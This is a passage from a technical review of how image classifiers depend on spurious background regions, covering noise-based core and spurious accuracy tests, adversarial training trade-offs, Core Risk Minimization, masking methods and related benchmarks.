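EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 are 9.2 points apart in core accuracy, but this pair is a poor example. Noise outside the core raises EfficientNet-B4's accuracy by 4 points, which is too much to be chance with more than 200,000 test pictures. The noise may help partly by hiding distractions, but the model's clean accuracy is also suspiciously low. Without noise, it scores 2.3 points below EfficientNet-B0, a smaller and normally less accurate network. The larger EfficientNet versions are designed for larger pictures than the 224 by 224 pixels of the masks, which may have lowered EfficientNet-B4's clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50 shows a similar gain of 3.1 points with noise, while ResNet-34 and a Wide ResNet-50 gain less than half a point.

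Comparing ResNet-50 with Swin-T supports the same point without this problem. Their clean accuracies differ by 0.03 points and their core accuracies by 7 points. Swin-T has the higher core accuracy but only half the RCS of ResNet-50.

### Human-drawn masks and ten classes

All the masks used for these results come from one robust model, so an error in its activation maps could affect every network's score. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this problem by using the hand-drawn object masks in their dataset, RIVAL10. Each of its ten broad classes combines two ImageNet classes. The truck class, for example, combines moving vans and semi-trailers. About 5,000 of the images are in the test set.

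The main comparison covers 17 networks, each with a new final layer for the ten classes. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) uses the same formula as RCS, with the whole object in place of the core regions. Each network's score uses about 350,000 images with noise on the object and as many with noise on everything else.

Some findings match those from the larger dataset. Adversarially trained ResNets have the lowest RFS of all the groups, far below that of standard ResNets. CLIP training lowers RFS in both ResNets and transformers. This reduction can't come only from comparing images with captions during classification, because the new final layer replaces that comparison, but the captions may still have shaped what the network learned. Larger patches also lower RFS.

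The comparison between transformers and ResNets is less clear than in the larger dataset, because RFS rises with noise for transformers but not for ResNets. Among transformers, DeiT networks, which are trained only on ImageNet with heavy augmentation, have a much lower RFS than the original vision transformers, which were also trained on a larger image dataset. This fits the conjecture about augmentation, but the difference in training data could also explain the gap.

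Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Transformers kept most of their accuracy, while adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet, lost the most. When the researchers retrained the final layer on these grey-background pictures, only the transformers classified them without a substantial loss of accuracy. So even where transformers use the background, their features contain enough information about the object to classify the image without it. This is a good reason not to treat their low RCS at σ = 0.25 as a general weakness.

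The class has a large effect on RFS too. Ships and birds score low for many networks, and heatmaps highlight water and coasts for ships and twigs and branches for birds. The researchers repeated the noise test with the same total amount of noise on object and background, and the rankings of the networks barely changed, so the size of the regions is unlikely to explain the results. Still, both studies come from the same research group and use ImageNet pictures, so they are less independent than their different masks suggest.

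### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on the surroundings

Adversarially trained networks score surprisingly low, given that this training is meant to make networks more dependable. In the 42-network study, mean RCS falls from 44% for the standard ResNets to 38% for the adversarially trained ones. The drop comes entirely from the two networks trained against the stronger attack, with an l2 limit of 3, which average 31%. The two with a limit of 1 average 45%, slightly above the standard networks.

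Lower clean accuracy accounts for much of this fall. The two networks with a limit of 3 classify about 81% of the clean pictures correctly, against 89% for the standard pair. When clean accuracy is taken as the ceiling, the average scores are nearly the same, at 64% for the two networks and 66% for the standard pair. The evidence from RIVAL10 is stronger, because every network is more than 90% accurate and the adversarially trained ones still have a much lower RFS, although the strength of the attack made little difference there.

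Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simple model whose prediction is a weighted sum of features, θ · x. The true value y depends only on the core features, plus some random noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. An attacker can add a change δ to the features, up to a limit ε, and training minimises the squared error under the worst such change. For a single example, that worst case is

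max (y − θ · (x + δ))² = (|y − θ · x| + ε‖θ‖)²

The term ε‖θ‖ is the furthest the attacker can move the prediction. How to measure the size of the weights, ‖θ‖, depends on how the attacker's limit works:

- An l2 limit restricts the root of the sum of squared changes. ‖θ‖ is then the root of the sum of squared weights.
- An l1 limit restricts the sum of the changes, and ‖θ‖ is the largest single weight.
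- An l∞ limit restricts the largest change to any one feature, and ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

Suppose that y is twice a core feature, and that a spurious feature equals the core feature in all the training data. Weights of (2, 0), which use only the core feature, predict as well as weights of (1, 1), which use both. The table shows how far an attacker with ε = 1 can move each prediction.

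| Weights (core, spurious) | l2 limit | l1 limit | l∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |

Under an l2 or l1 limit, using the spurious feature makes the model harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide a limited total change between two features. Under an l∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so using the spurious feature gives no advantage unless it has a larger scale than the core feature. For example, if the spurious feature is always three times the core feature, weights of (0, ⅔) give the same prediction, and an l∞ attacker can change that prediction by only 0.67.

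Sharing the weight between the core and spurious features causes errors when their correlation breaks. If the core feature is 1 but the spurious feature is 0 in a new picture, the weights (1, 1) predict 1 instead of 2. The researchers also simulated this change with five features, two of them core. A model trained on all five was consistently more vulnerable than one trained on only the core features.

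They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half with l2 limits and half with l∞ limits. Both RFS and RCS fell as the l2 limit rose, which the theory predicts. With l∞ limits, RFS fell but RCS did not. The researchers conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale in the 1,000-class dataset, because a small change to a background is enough to make it resemble another class's background. This would fit the theory, but it is untested because they didn't measure the scale.

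Another experiment tests the mechanism more directly. The researchers gave a slight red tint to most pictures in five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and a slight green tint to most pictures in the other five. When the test pictures had the same tints, the trained network was more accurate under attack the more closely the tint matched the class. In the most extreme comparison, the closer match raised accuracy about four times as much under attack as it did without one. A spurious feature can therefore help a real network resist attacks, although an artificial tint is much simpler than a pond or a branch.

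### Newer vision transformers and vision-language models

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) supports the conclusion that training matters as much as design, though it uses different scores. It removes one of a picture's 196 patches at a time and records how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. A transformer can process an incomplete set of patches, so the gap doesn't need an artificial fill. Transformers with the same architecture but different training, with or without labels, differed substantially in how much they relied on the surroundings. The test may underestimate reliance on large, repetitive backgrounds such as a pond, because removing one patch leaves the rest of the background in place.

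Language models that accept pictures contain a vision encoder, which converts the picture into numbers for the language part. *SpurLens* examines the encoder of one such model, Qwen2-VL. It trains simple classifiers on the encoder's output for the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet and compares how often they recognise the object with and without a spurious cue in the picture. The gap was about as large as for the full model, which suggests that much of the dependence on such cues arises in the encoder. Training the classifiers on more data reduced the gap.

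*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises the CounterAnimals benchmark for using accuracy alone to measure CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. The benchmark divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to how accurately CLIP classifies them, and the hard set is supposed to contain unusual backgrounds. But a photograph may be hard because of the animal itself, and CLIP may be relying on the background when it classifies an easy one correctly. The paper instead proposes grouping a picture's patches into meaningful regions, masking one region at a time and measuring how the prediction changes. This resembles the noise test, except that the regions come from the picture itself instead of from a robust model.

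### Core Risk Minimization

The masks can also help train a network. Standard training minimises the average error on the training pictures, whatever region the network uses. Singla and colleagues propose Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), which minimises the average error on pictures with noise outside the core:

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y)

f is the network, ℓ is the error on a picture x with label y, c is the core mask, and z is Gaussian noise. The average covers the pictures and the noise. A network that depends on the water will make more errors when the water is noisy, so training pushes it to rely on the bird. For a picture without a known core mask, c is 1 everywhere, which removes the noise and restores standard training. Singla and colleagues wanted this option for cases like the matchstick outside the frame, where the flame is the best evidence available.

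Averaging over all possible noise would take too much computation, so the program draws one noise pattern for each picture. In early trials, networks adapted too closely to noisy surroundings and became less accurate on clean pictures. Leaving the noise out of randomly chosen batches, for example half of them, reduced this problem.

A second technique, saliency regularization, doesn't add noise. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty is

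‖(1 − c) ⊙ ∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)‖²

or the sum of the squared gradients, with each pixel's gradient multiplied by 1 − c first. The penalty is large when small changes to the surroundings would affect the error, and gradients on the core cost nothing. The two techniques work well together because one alters the picture before the network processes it and the other uses the gradients afterwards.

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 15 passes over the extended dataset's training pictures, with four runs per method. They used no random cropping or other augmentation because the masks matched only the central crop of each picture. The table gives the averages and the reported spread.

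| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% ± 0.7 | 52.0% ± 2.0 | 12.1% ± 1.8 | 62% ± 4 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% ± 0.7 | 59.2% ± 6.4 | 11.5% ± 5.7 | 69% ± 10 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% ± 0.1 | 54.4% ± 1.7 | 12.4% ± 2.4 | 63% ± 5 |
| Both | 75.0% ± 0.2 | 63.9% ± 2.9 | 9.0% ± 3.0 | 76% ± 6 |

Using both techniques raises core accuracy by 11.8 points and halves the loss from noise on the surroundings, from 22 points to 11. If the spread is a standard deviation over the four runs, the gain in core accuracy is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.6-point gain in clean accuracy is less than two standard errors, so it is safer to say that clean accuracy didn't fall than that it improved.

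### What the gain means

Training and testing use the same kind of noise, and the masks for both come from the same robust model. The test is slightly easier than training because it dilates the core masks, which leaves more of the area around the object intact. A network could therefore gain core accuracy by becoming more robust to noise outside the mask, without relying any less on the surroundings in an ordinary photograph.

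General tolerance of noise can't be the whole explanation, since it would also have raised spurious accuracy, which fell slightly. The network may have learned to use the area with the least noise, because in the noisy training pictures that area always contains the core regions. Such a network would do well when noise covers the surroundings and badly when noise covers the bird, because it would then use the pond. Core accuracy and RCS would both rise, even if the network still used the pond in pictures without noise.

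The gradient penalty uses the masks but not the noise, so it offers a partial check on whether the improvement comes from training with the same noise as the test. On its own, the penalty raises core accuracy by 2.4 points, less than two standard errors, and RCS by about one point, so most of the improvement depends on training with that noise. Adding the penalty to noise training seems to help further, but this is uncertain because the noise-only runs varied so much.

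A more convincing test would use masks from another source and a disturbance absent from training, such as a different background. Singla and colleagues evaluated the trained networks only on the test set of their own dataset. They call the results preliminary and say they aimed to show that such training is feasible.

Like ViT-T/16, the standard network in this experiment is weak but has a high RCS. Its RCS of 62% is higher than that of any of the 42 pretrained networks, the highest being 57% for ResNet-34, but its core accuracy of 52% is lower than that of 41 of them. Even with both techniques, its core accuracy is 64%, higher than that of only three pretrained networks. However, the pretrained networks had advantages such as augmentation and, in most cases, earlier training on the test pictures.

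Augmentation would make the comparison fairer. Singla and colleagues suggest either applying the same random crop to an image and its stored mask, or using the robust model to generate a new mask each time the image is altered. Either method would show whether CoRM still raises core accuracy in a network that starts near the pretrained ResNet-50's 84%, which leaves much less room for improvement.

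## Assumptions that limit what the accuracies can show

Core accuracy and spurious accuracy measure how often a classifier is right on noisy images. Using them to judge what the classifier relies on requires further assumptions about the noise, the masks, the features and the test images. When these assumptions fail, the accuracies can overstate or understate the classifier's dependence on spurious regions.

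### What noise removes and what it adds

The test assumes that adding noise to a region only removes information. But noise removes some kinds of information more than others, and it can also add information.

Gaussian noise hides fine detail much better than colour or coarse shape. The noise at each pixel is independent, so it largely cancels out over an area, and the average of n pixels has noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n. At σ = 0.25 and without clipping, the average of a block of 16 by 16 pixels is typically off by only 0.25/16, or about 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The noise therefore hides the ripples on a pond but leaves the pond visible as a large blue area. A classifier that recognises ponds by their colour may lose much less accuracy than one that recognises them by their ripples, even if both depend on the pond equally.

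The grain of the noise is also a texture, and a network may treat it as evidence for another class, much as the masked patches that Balasubramanian discusses made ResNets favour "maze" and "crossword". Researchers call this missingness bias. Core and spurious accuracy can't reveal it because they record only whether an answer is wrong. Listing the wrong answers would help distinguish this bias from the effect of lost detail. If the network mistakes noisy drakes for other ducks, lost detail is the likely cause. If it gives the same few wrong answers for images from many unrelated classes, it is probably responding to the grain.

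Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black patches because black patches are less like the images the network was trained on and make errors in the mask matter more. Singla and colleagues add that noise is simple and that the noise level, σ, controls how much of the context remains.

| Disturbance | What remains of the region | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Colour and coarse shape | Grain |
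| Blur | Colour and coarse shape | Unnatural smoothness |
| Black or grey fill | Its outline | A flat area with sharp edges |
| Inpainting (generated content) | Nothing, if it works | New objects or visible flaws |
| Leaving out a transformer's patches | Nothing within those patches | A gap, but no fill |

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, blurred parts of aircraft photographs because blurring suppresses detail and creates fewer sharp edges than filling a region with a constant colour. But blurring has little effect on a region that is already smooth, so it would be a poor way to test whether a classifier uses calm water or a clear sky.

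Evidence on flat fills comes from Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, who tested networks on ImageNet-9, a set of pictures in nine broad categories with several versions of each background. A ResNet-50 with standard training classified 76.2% of the original pictures correctly and 72.8% when the background came from another picture of the same category. Accuracy fell to 58.7% with a random background and 60.1% with a neutral one. A neutral background removes the false clues that a natural-looking random one can contain, but it looks artificial. The similar results suggest that neither problem reduces accuracy much more than the other, although two different errors could happen to be about the same size.

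The choice of replacement matters more in another experiment by Wang and Lu, which changes values inside the network instead of pixels. They measure the cue residual, which is the distance between the network's class probabilities after the change and those it gives for the same picture without the cue, divided by the distance before the change. A residual of 0 means the cue's influence is gone, and 1 means it is as strong as before. Setting the values at the cue's location to zero left a residual of 0.47, using their average over the training pictures left 0.38, and using the values the network computes for a matching picture without the cue left 0.19. Zeros and averages are loosely comparable to black and grey fills, so this result favours realistic replacements.

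Realistic replacements are harder to make than noise. For one dataset of dogs in different environments, Wang and Lu needed backgrounds without dogs, so they used an inpainting model to erase the dogs from other pictures. The model generated three versions of each background, and a detector checked them for animals that remained or that the model had added. Wang and Lu still rejected 7.2% of the automatically edited pictures, for reasons such as damage to the dog or visible flaws. Noise needs no such checks, a considerable advantage with more than 200,000 test pictures.

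Leaving out patches avoids the need for a fill, but where in the network they are left out matters. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) compared ways of discarding half of a picture's patches to save computation. FastV, which discards patches partway through the network, reduced average accuracy over eight datasets only from 79.9% to 79.7%. By that stage, however, the remaining patches may already contain information from the discarded ones. Another method chose patches by their similarity to a text prompt, then processed the picture again with only the chosen half, and its average accuracy was 59.1%.

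Zawish and Davy's own method blacks out the background and discards half of the patches, which lowers average accuracy to 48.2%. This doesn't show that black fill caused the loss, because discarding patches may also contribute. The method also separates the object from the background automatically, so it may sometimes black out part of the object.

Remove-and-retrain is a more thorough remedy for unfamiliar pictures. Researchers retrain the classifier on pictures with the same disturbance, then test it again. This makes the disturbance familiar, but the retrained network may have learned to use features that the original did not use, so the test would show what information the pictures still contain, not what the original classifier used. For grey backgrounds, Moayeri and colleagues compromised by retraining only the final layer, which leaves the network's features unchanged.

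### Regions that replace or complete each other

Adding noise to one region at a time shows the effect of losing that region while the other stays intact, but it doesn't show how the classifier uses the regions together.

Suppose two classifiers label every clean picture of a drake correctly. The first is right if either the bird or the pond is intact, and the second only if both are. Noise on a single region therefore never causes an error in the first classifier and always causes one in the second. Both have a core-spurious gap of zero and an undefined RCS, so neither measure distinguishes them.

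Core and spurious accuracy are both 100% for the first classifier and both 0% for the second. But a classifier that tolerates any noise also scores 100% on both, and one that fails under any noise also scores 0% on both. Two more tests can distinguish all four classifiers.

| Invented classifier | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Noise on both regions | Noise on a random region elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
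| Needs either region | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Tolerates all noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Needs both regions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fails under any noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result with noise on both regions can also be written as a single number:

interaction = drop from noise on both − (drop from core noise + drop from spurious noise)

For the classifier that needs only one of the two regions, this difference is 100 − (0 + 0) = 100 points, because accuracy falls only when both regions are noisy. For the classifier that needs both, it is 100 − (100 + 100) = −100 points, because noise in either region alone already causes the full loss. A value near zero means that the loss with both regions noisy is roughly the sum of the two separate losses. The classifier that fails under any noise also scores −100, so a negative value has to be checked against the loss from noise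 in the random region.

In the revised test, noise on both regions is simply noise of strength σ over the whole picture.

The revised test also adds both kinds of noise to the same pictures, so a program can record which pictures survive each one. Pictures that the classifier gets right in both tests, or wrong in both, cancel out of the gap:

core-spurious gap = share right only when the core is intact − share right only when the surroundings are intact

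Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 pictures, once with only the core intact and once with only the surroundings intact. It gets 40 right in both tests, 30 wrong in both, 20 right only with the core intact, and 10 right only with the surroundings intact. Its core accuracy is 60% and its spurious accuracy is 50%, a gap of 10 points. The 70 pictures with the same result in both tests don't affect the gap. Another classifier could have the same gap with 10 pictures right only with the core intact and none right only with the surroundings intact. Publishing all four shares would show this difference without running the classifiers again.

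Wang and Lu tested a case with two cues in UrbanCars, a dataset whose images combine a cut-out car with an urban or rural scene and a second object. In training, the scene and the second object each match the car's class 95% of the time. They judged networks by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of car, scene and object that the network classifies worst. To reduce a cue's influence, they replaced the network's internal values at the cue's location with a learned estimate of what those values would be without the cue.

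| Cue corrected | Worst-group accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – |
| Scene | 68.1% | 20.4 points |
| Second object | 65.8% | 18.1 points |
| Both at once | 78.3% | 30.6 points |

The separate gains add up to 38.5 points, about 8 more than the gain from correcting both cues at once. Part of this difference may come from the measure, since the worst combination can change after a correction. But correcting the scene also raised the residual for the second object from 1.00 to 1.05, so the network relied slightly more on that object, a shift that testing each region alone would not reveal.

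### Random regions of equal size as a control

A drop in accuracy is easier to interpret next to the drop from adding the same amount of noise to a random region of equal size. If noise on the water lowers accuracy by 40 points and noise on random regions lowers it by 10, most of the loss depends on where the noise falls. If both lower it by 40, the classifier may simply be sensitive to noise.

For comparison with the patch under test, Sharma blurred a random patch of each aircraft picture, and also a larger area around each patch. Wang and Lu averaged results over five random regions for each cue, all the same size as the cue and not overlapping it. They also tried regions right next to the cue, and sham edits that replaced a background with another of the same kind, such as water with other water. The random regions and sham edits didn't reproduce the pattern seen when the cue was changed.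 Neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect, probably because a network combines information from adjacent areas.

For the noise test, a program could use a mask from another picture or move the picture's own mask to a new position. Both options keep the mask's soft edges and approximate size. A moved mask may cover part of the object, so the program should try several positions and either average the results or exclude positions that overlap the object.

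The random-region control doesn't work for a region that fills more than half of a picture, because no other region of equal size can avoid overlapping it. Wang and Lu left such cases out of this comparison. The control is therefore suitable for testing fingers or a bird's head, but usually not the complement of a core mask.

### Masks that cover too much or too little

An accuracy drop is evidence of dependence on water only if the mask covers the water and little else. If a heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, workers may correctly label the feature as wires, but noise added using that heatmap would degrade the cougar too. It would then be unclear whether the drop came from the wires or the cougar.

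Some evidence of an object also lies outside the object's region. A drake's reflection is on the water, so adding noise to the bird leaves the reflection intact, and a classifier that uses the reflection will have high spurious accuracy without relying on the pond itself. A classifier can also recognize the bird from the outline of the noisy patch. This is more likely with sharp-edged, hand-drawn masks than with the blurry activation maps.

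The full title of Wang and Lu's paper, *Inference Dynamics: Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, suggests a more serious problem for any test that disturbs a region. The removal it refers to takes place inside the network, in four steps:

1. Run the network on a picture, and again on a copy in which only the cue is different or missing.
2. At one layer of the first run, replace the values at the cue's location with those from the second run.
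3. Let the network finish, and record the score for the class it originally chose.
4. Divide the fall in that score by the fall that results from removing the cue from the picture itself.

A result of 1 means that replacing the values at the cue's location works as well as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means that it has no effect. In early layers, the replacement undoes most of the cue's effect. In 86% to 93% of cases on the two main datasets, the result later fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three of the layers tested, typically starting between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence has spread to other locations, so changing the original location removes little of it.

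The noise test disturbs the picture before the first layer, so this finding doesn't mean that a classifier keeps using water that was hidden from the start. Wang and Lu judge every later replacement against removing the cue from the picture. Their result therefore supports disturbing pixels instead of internal values.

The activation maps come from the last grid in the robust model. Wang and Lu found that the differences caused by a cue usually spread beyond its original location before control from that location was lost. A map from a late layer may therefore show where information ended up and miss part of where it came from. Wang and Lu studied ordinary networks, not Singla and Feizi's robust model, so how much this affects these masks is unknown.

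Wang and Lu also measured the effect of incorrect masks. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds that includes each bird's exact outline. They deliberately damaged the background masks and used them to correct the network's reliance on the background. The table gives the results for the most severe errors. A lower residual means the correction removed more of the background's influence.

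| Error in the background mask | Worst-group accuracy | Cue residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 0.15 |
| Enlarged by 40% | 80.9% | 0.26 |
| Shifted by 10% of the picture's width or height | 78.9% | 0.32 |
| Shrunk by 40% from the edge | 76.4% | 0.41 |
| Holes covering 40% of the mask | 70.7% | 0.61 |

Making holes in the mask did more harm than shrinking it by the same area. Wang and Lu attribute this to the holes leaving several separate pieces of the cue untouched. Salient ImageNet's merged spurious masks can have similar gaps, for example where the top-65 cutoff leaves out reeds.

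Wang and Lu conclude that a mask that is slightly too large is better than one that is too small. This is plausible, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figures. The same method reached 93.8% on Waterbirds in the main comparison but 85.4% with undamaged masks in this test, and Wang and Lu don't explain the difference. The result for enlarged masks is also hard to interpret. If the background already fills more than about 71% of the picture, enlarging its mask by 40% would cover the whole bird, yet worst-group accuracy fell by less than 5 points.

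In the noise test, a mask that is too large also degrades part of the region that should stay intact. Researchers can check whether the masks are accurate enough by repeating the test with slightly smaller and slightly larger ones. If the ranking of two classifiers changes, the masks are too inaccurate to decide between them.

### Features missing from the list

The original core accuracy assumes that the labels cover every spurious feature a classifier might use. But a network with a different design or different training data from the robust ResNet-50 may use features other than the five labelled for each class.

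The revised test largely solves this problem for anything outside the object, but not for misleading cues on the object itself. Graffiti on a freight car is spurious under the workers' instructions, but if the core mask covers the side of the car, the revised test counts the graffiti as core. A classifier that relies on the graffiti then gets credit for recognising the car.

Some cues, such as the gender and race that Singla and Feizi mention, have no separate region. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that Zawish and Davy used, the misleading cue is the person's gender, which is visible in the face. Blacking out the background leaves this cue in place, and covering the face would remove nearly everything else of interest.

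Core and spurious accuracy can also miss a classifier's dependence on a colour tint that covers the whole picture. Suppose a camera gives all its pictures a slight red tint, and most of them show the same class. Adding noise to only the bird or only the pond leaves the tint on the rest of the picture, and even inside the noisy region the average colour hardly changes. A classifier that relied only on the tint could therefore keep a high accuracy in both tests and appear very tolerant of noise. Adding noise everywhere wouldn't reveal the dependence either, but removing the tint would.

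The robust model can also miss fine patterns that ordinary networks use and people can't see. If such a pattern lies on the object, adding noise to the core will destroy it and lower spurious accuracy. The drop would correctly show that the network relies on the object's region, but not that it recognises a head or a wing.

Labelling more than five features per class would help, as would using several robust models. The features could also come from the network being tested. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of internal values as a combination of a few features from a large collection. It learned 8,192 candidate features from the 768 channels in the last stage of an aircraft classifier. Some corresponded to recognisable parts, such as the struts between a biplane's wings or an airliner's windows.

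This avoids the assumption that the tested network uses the same features as a robust one. But several of Sharma's features mixed different things. One responded to the landing gear of a single aircraft type and to various areas of the fuselage and around the engines. The maps had only 7 by 7 cells, the same coarse grid as in Salient ImageNet, so inaccurate masks would still be a problem.

### Test pictures that the networks have already seen

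The pictures in Salient ImageNet come from ImageNet's training set, so most of the 42 networks had already trained on them with the correct labels. The accuracies of those networks therefore don't measure performance on new pictures, which is what accuracy normally measures.

Testing a network on pictures it was trained on can affect core and spurious accuracy as well as clean accuracy. A network that has learned a particular photograph may recognise it from any part left intact, such as an unusual rock beside the duck. Either region is then enough for a correct answer, so both accuracies are too high and the gap between them is too small. The ResNet-50 results fit this explanation. The gap was about 27 points for the ready-made version and about 40 for the version that Singla and colleagues trained without the test pictures. However, the second version was also trained without the usual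 data augmentation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training on the test pictures.

Testing on training images affects comparisons with zero-shot CLIP most. CLIP may have seen some of the same photographs on the web, but it didn't train on them with ImageNet's class labels. This difference in training partly explains CLIP's lower clean accuracy on this test set, and may also partly explain its greater sensitivity to noise. Part of the gap between CLIP and the other transformers may disappear on pictures that are new to all of them.

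Singla and colleagues used training pictures because the method needs many pictures for each spurious feature, and ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 per class. The top 65 pictures for a feature are 5% of the roughly 1,300 training pictures in a class. Taking 5% of a class's test pictures would leave two or three, far too few to measure an accuracy drop.

Networks trained only on the extended dataset's training pictures avoid the problem, but retraining all 42 would take a lot of compute. Testing the existing networks on a smaller set of held-out pictures would take less and would show whether their ranking changes. The 750 validation pictures in *Hard ImageNet* already have hand-drawn masks, though they cover only 15 classes. A larger held-out set could use masks from the robust model, which can process any picture. That would also test the masks on pictures that are new to the robust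 model, which was itself trained on ImageNet.

### Spurious features that help

A spurious feature can still be useful evidence, as a flame is for a matchstick, even though the word "spurious" suggests that a good classifier would ignore it.

The jets of water from a fireboat aren't part of the boat, so they count as spurious, but from a distance they may be the clearest sign that it isn't a tug. A classifier that uses the jets may lose core accuracy even though it's using the picture sensibly.

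Singla and colleagues counted 84 classes harmed and 17 helped, which suggests that harm is more common. But they compared how strong the features are in right and wrong answers and did not measure what would happen if the network ignored them.

Suppose a network labels 100 pictures "drake". Of these labels, 10 are wrong because of water, 15 are right only because of water, and 75 are right because of the bird, in pictures that show little water. The water feature is stronger on average in the wrongly labeled pictures than in the correctly labeled ones, so this class would count as one where the spurious feature does harm. Yet ignoring water would correct at most 10 labels and make 15 correct ones wrong.

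Removing a cue from real pictures also has mixed effects. In relative terms, Zawish and Davy's masking raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 82.5% on UrbanCars and 25.6% on Waterbirds, but lowered it by 70.0% on ImageNet-9 and 39.7% on MetaShifts, a dataset of objects in many different contexts. Worst-group accuracy fell on five of the eight datasets and rose on two. Some of the losses may come from the method's other changes, but removing the background doesn't always improve accuracy.

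Wang and Lu give separate results for pictures where the cue matches the class, such as waterbirds on water. The table compares a standard network's accuracy with and without the cue, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a transformer.

| Dataset | Pictures | Cue present | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Cue agrees with the class | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 75.8% | 85.7% |
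| UrbanCars | Both cues agree with the class | 98.3% | 90.7% |
| UrbanCars | Worst group | 47.7% | 63.8% |

Removing the cue costs 5.1 points on the Waterbirds pictures where it agrees with the class, and gains 9.9 points in the worst group. Whether the cue does more harm than good overall therefore depends on how often each kind of picture occurs. If a share p of future pictures resembles the worst group and the rest resembles the first, the change in accuracy is

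9.9p − 5.1(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above about 34%, or about 32% for UrbanCars. The calculation assumes that the network isn't retrained and that every picture resembles one of these two groups, so the thresholds' rough size matters more than their exact values. A low core accuracy shows that a classifier will do worse when the usual surroundings are missing, but working out the overall effect also requires an estimate of how often that will happen.

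## Whether tests on other kinds of images agree

The noise test measures a classifier's accuracy on images with noise added to one region, which are rare in practice. If a classifier relies on ponds to recognise ducks, that dependence should also appear in ordinary photographs of empty ponds or of ducks on grass. Researchers have built several such tests from ImageNet classes, so some of their results can be compared with those of the noise test.

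### The spurious feature without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to make a classifier choose the class. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. The photographs come from OpenImages, a public collection of 9 million pictures.

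The researchers found the features with a robust model by looking, in each class, for the combinations of units that vary most between training pictures, rather than examining units one at a time. Two people had to agree that a combination showed a spurious feature. This gave 322 features in 233 classes. By their count, Singla and Feizi's method had found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in the dataset, including hummingbird, koala and freight car. The count may be slightly high, because it includes bullet train, for which Singla and Feizi did label a spurious feature.

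The score is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the class a higher probability on the picture with the object than on the one without it, counting every possible pair of one of ImageNet's 50 validation pictures of the class and one of the 75 photographs without the object. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature should score 1, and one that can't tell the two sets apart scores about 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 classes.

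| Network | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on about 21,000 classes, then on the 1,000 | Trained on about 21,000 classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 | 0.651 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

The larger set of classes helps partly because it includes some of the spurious features, such as flags and bird feeders, as classes. A network limited to 1,000 classes has no correct label for an empty bird feeder, and "hummingbird" may be the best one available. The score therefore partly reflects which labels are available.

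A high AUC doesn't mean the classifier gives the right answer. One ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. Its AUC is high because it is less confident about those photographs than about real quills.

The photographs also aren't typical, because each entered the dataset only if at least two of four chosen classifiers predicted the class. The score therefore doesn't measure how often networks misclassify photographs of bird feeders in general. The researchers made a small check without this filter, using ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal buildings and US flags. Their own robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the bird feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". So the filter alone doesn't explain the effect, at least for this rather inaccurate network.

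In their review of earlier work, the researchers say that noise on core and spurious features had produced no significant difference in accuracy, which left it unclear whether the spurious features were harmful. The lack of a difference fits the four networks of 2021 but not the 2022 revision, which they also cite. There, ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy with noise on the core than with noise outside it. That difference shows a stronger dependence on the object but doesn't show that the spurious features are harmful in the researchers' sense. They are right that this was still unclear, because the noise test always leaves the object in the picture, even if degraded, and so can't show what the spurious feature does alone.

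### Backgrounds swapped between pictures

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as bird, fish and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. They mainly compare accuracy with a background from another picture of the same class to accuracy with one from a random class. Both versions contain cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects what the background shows.

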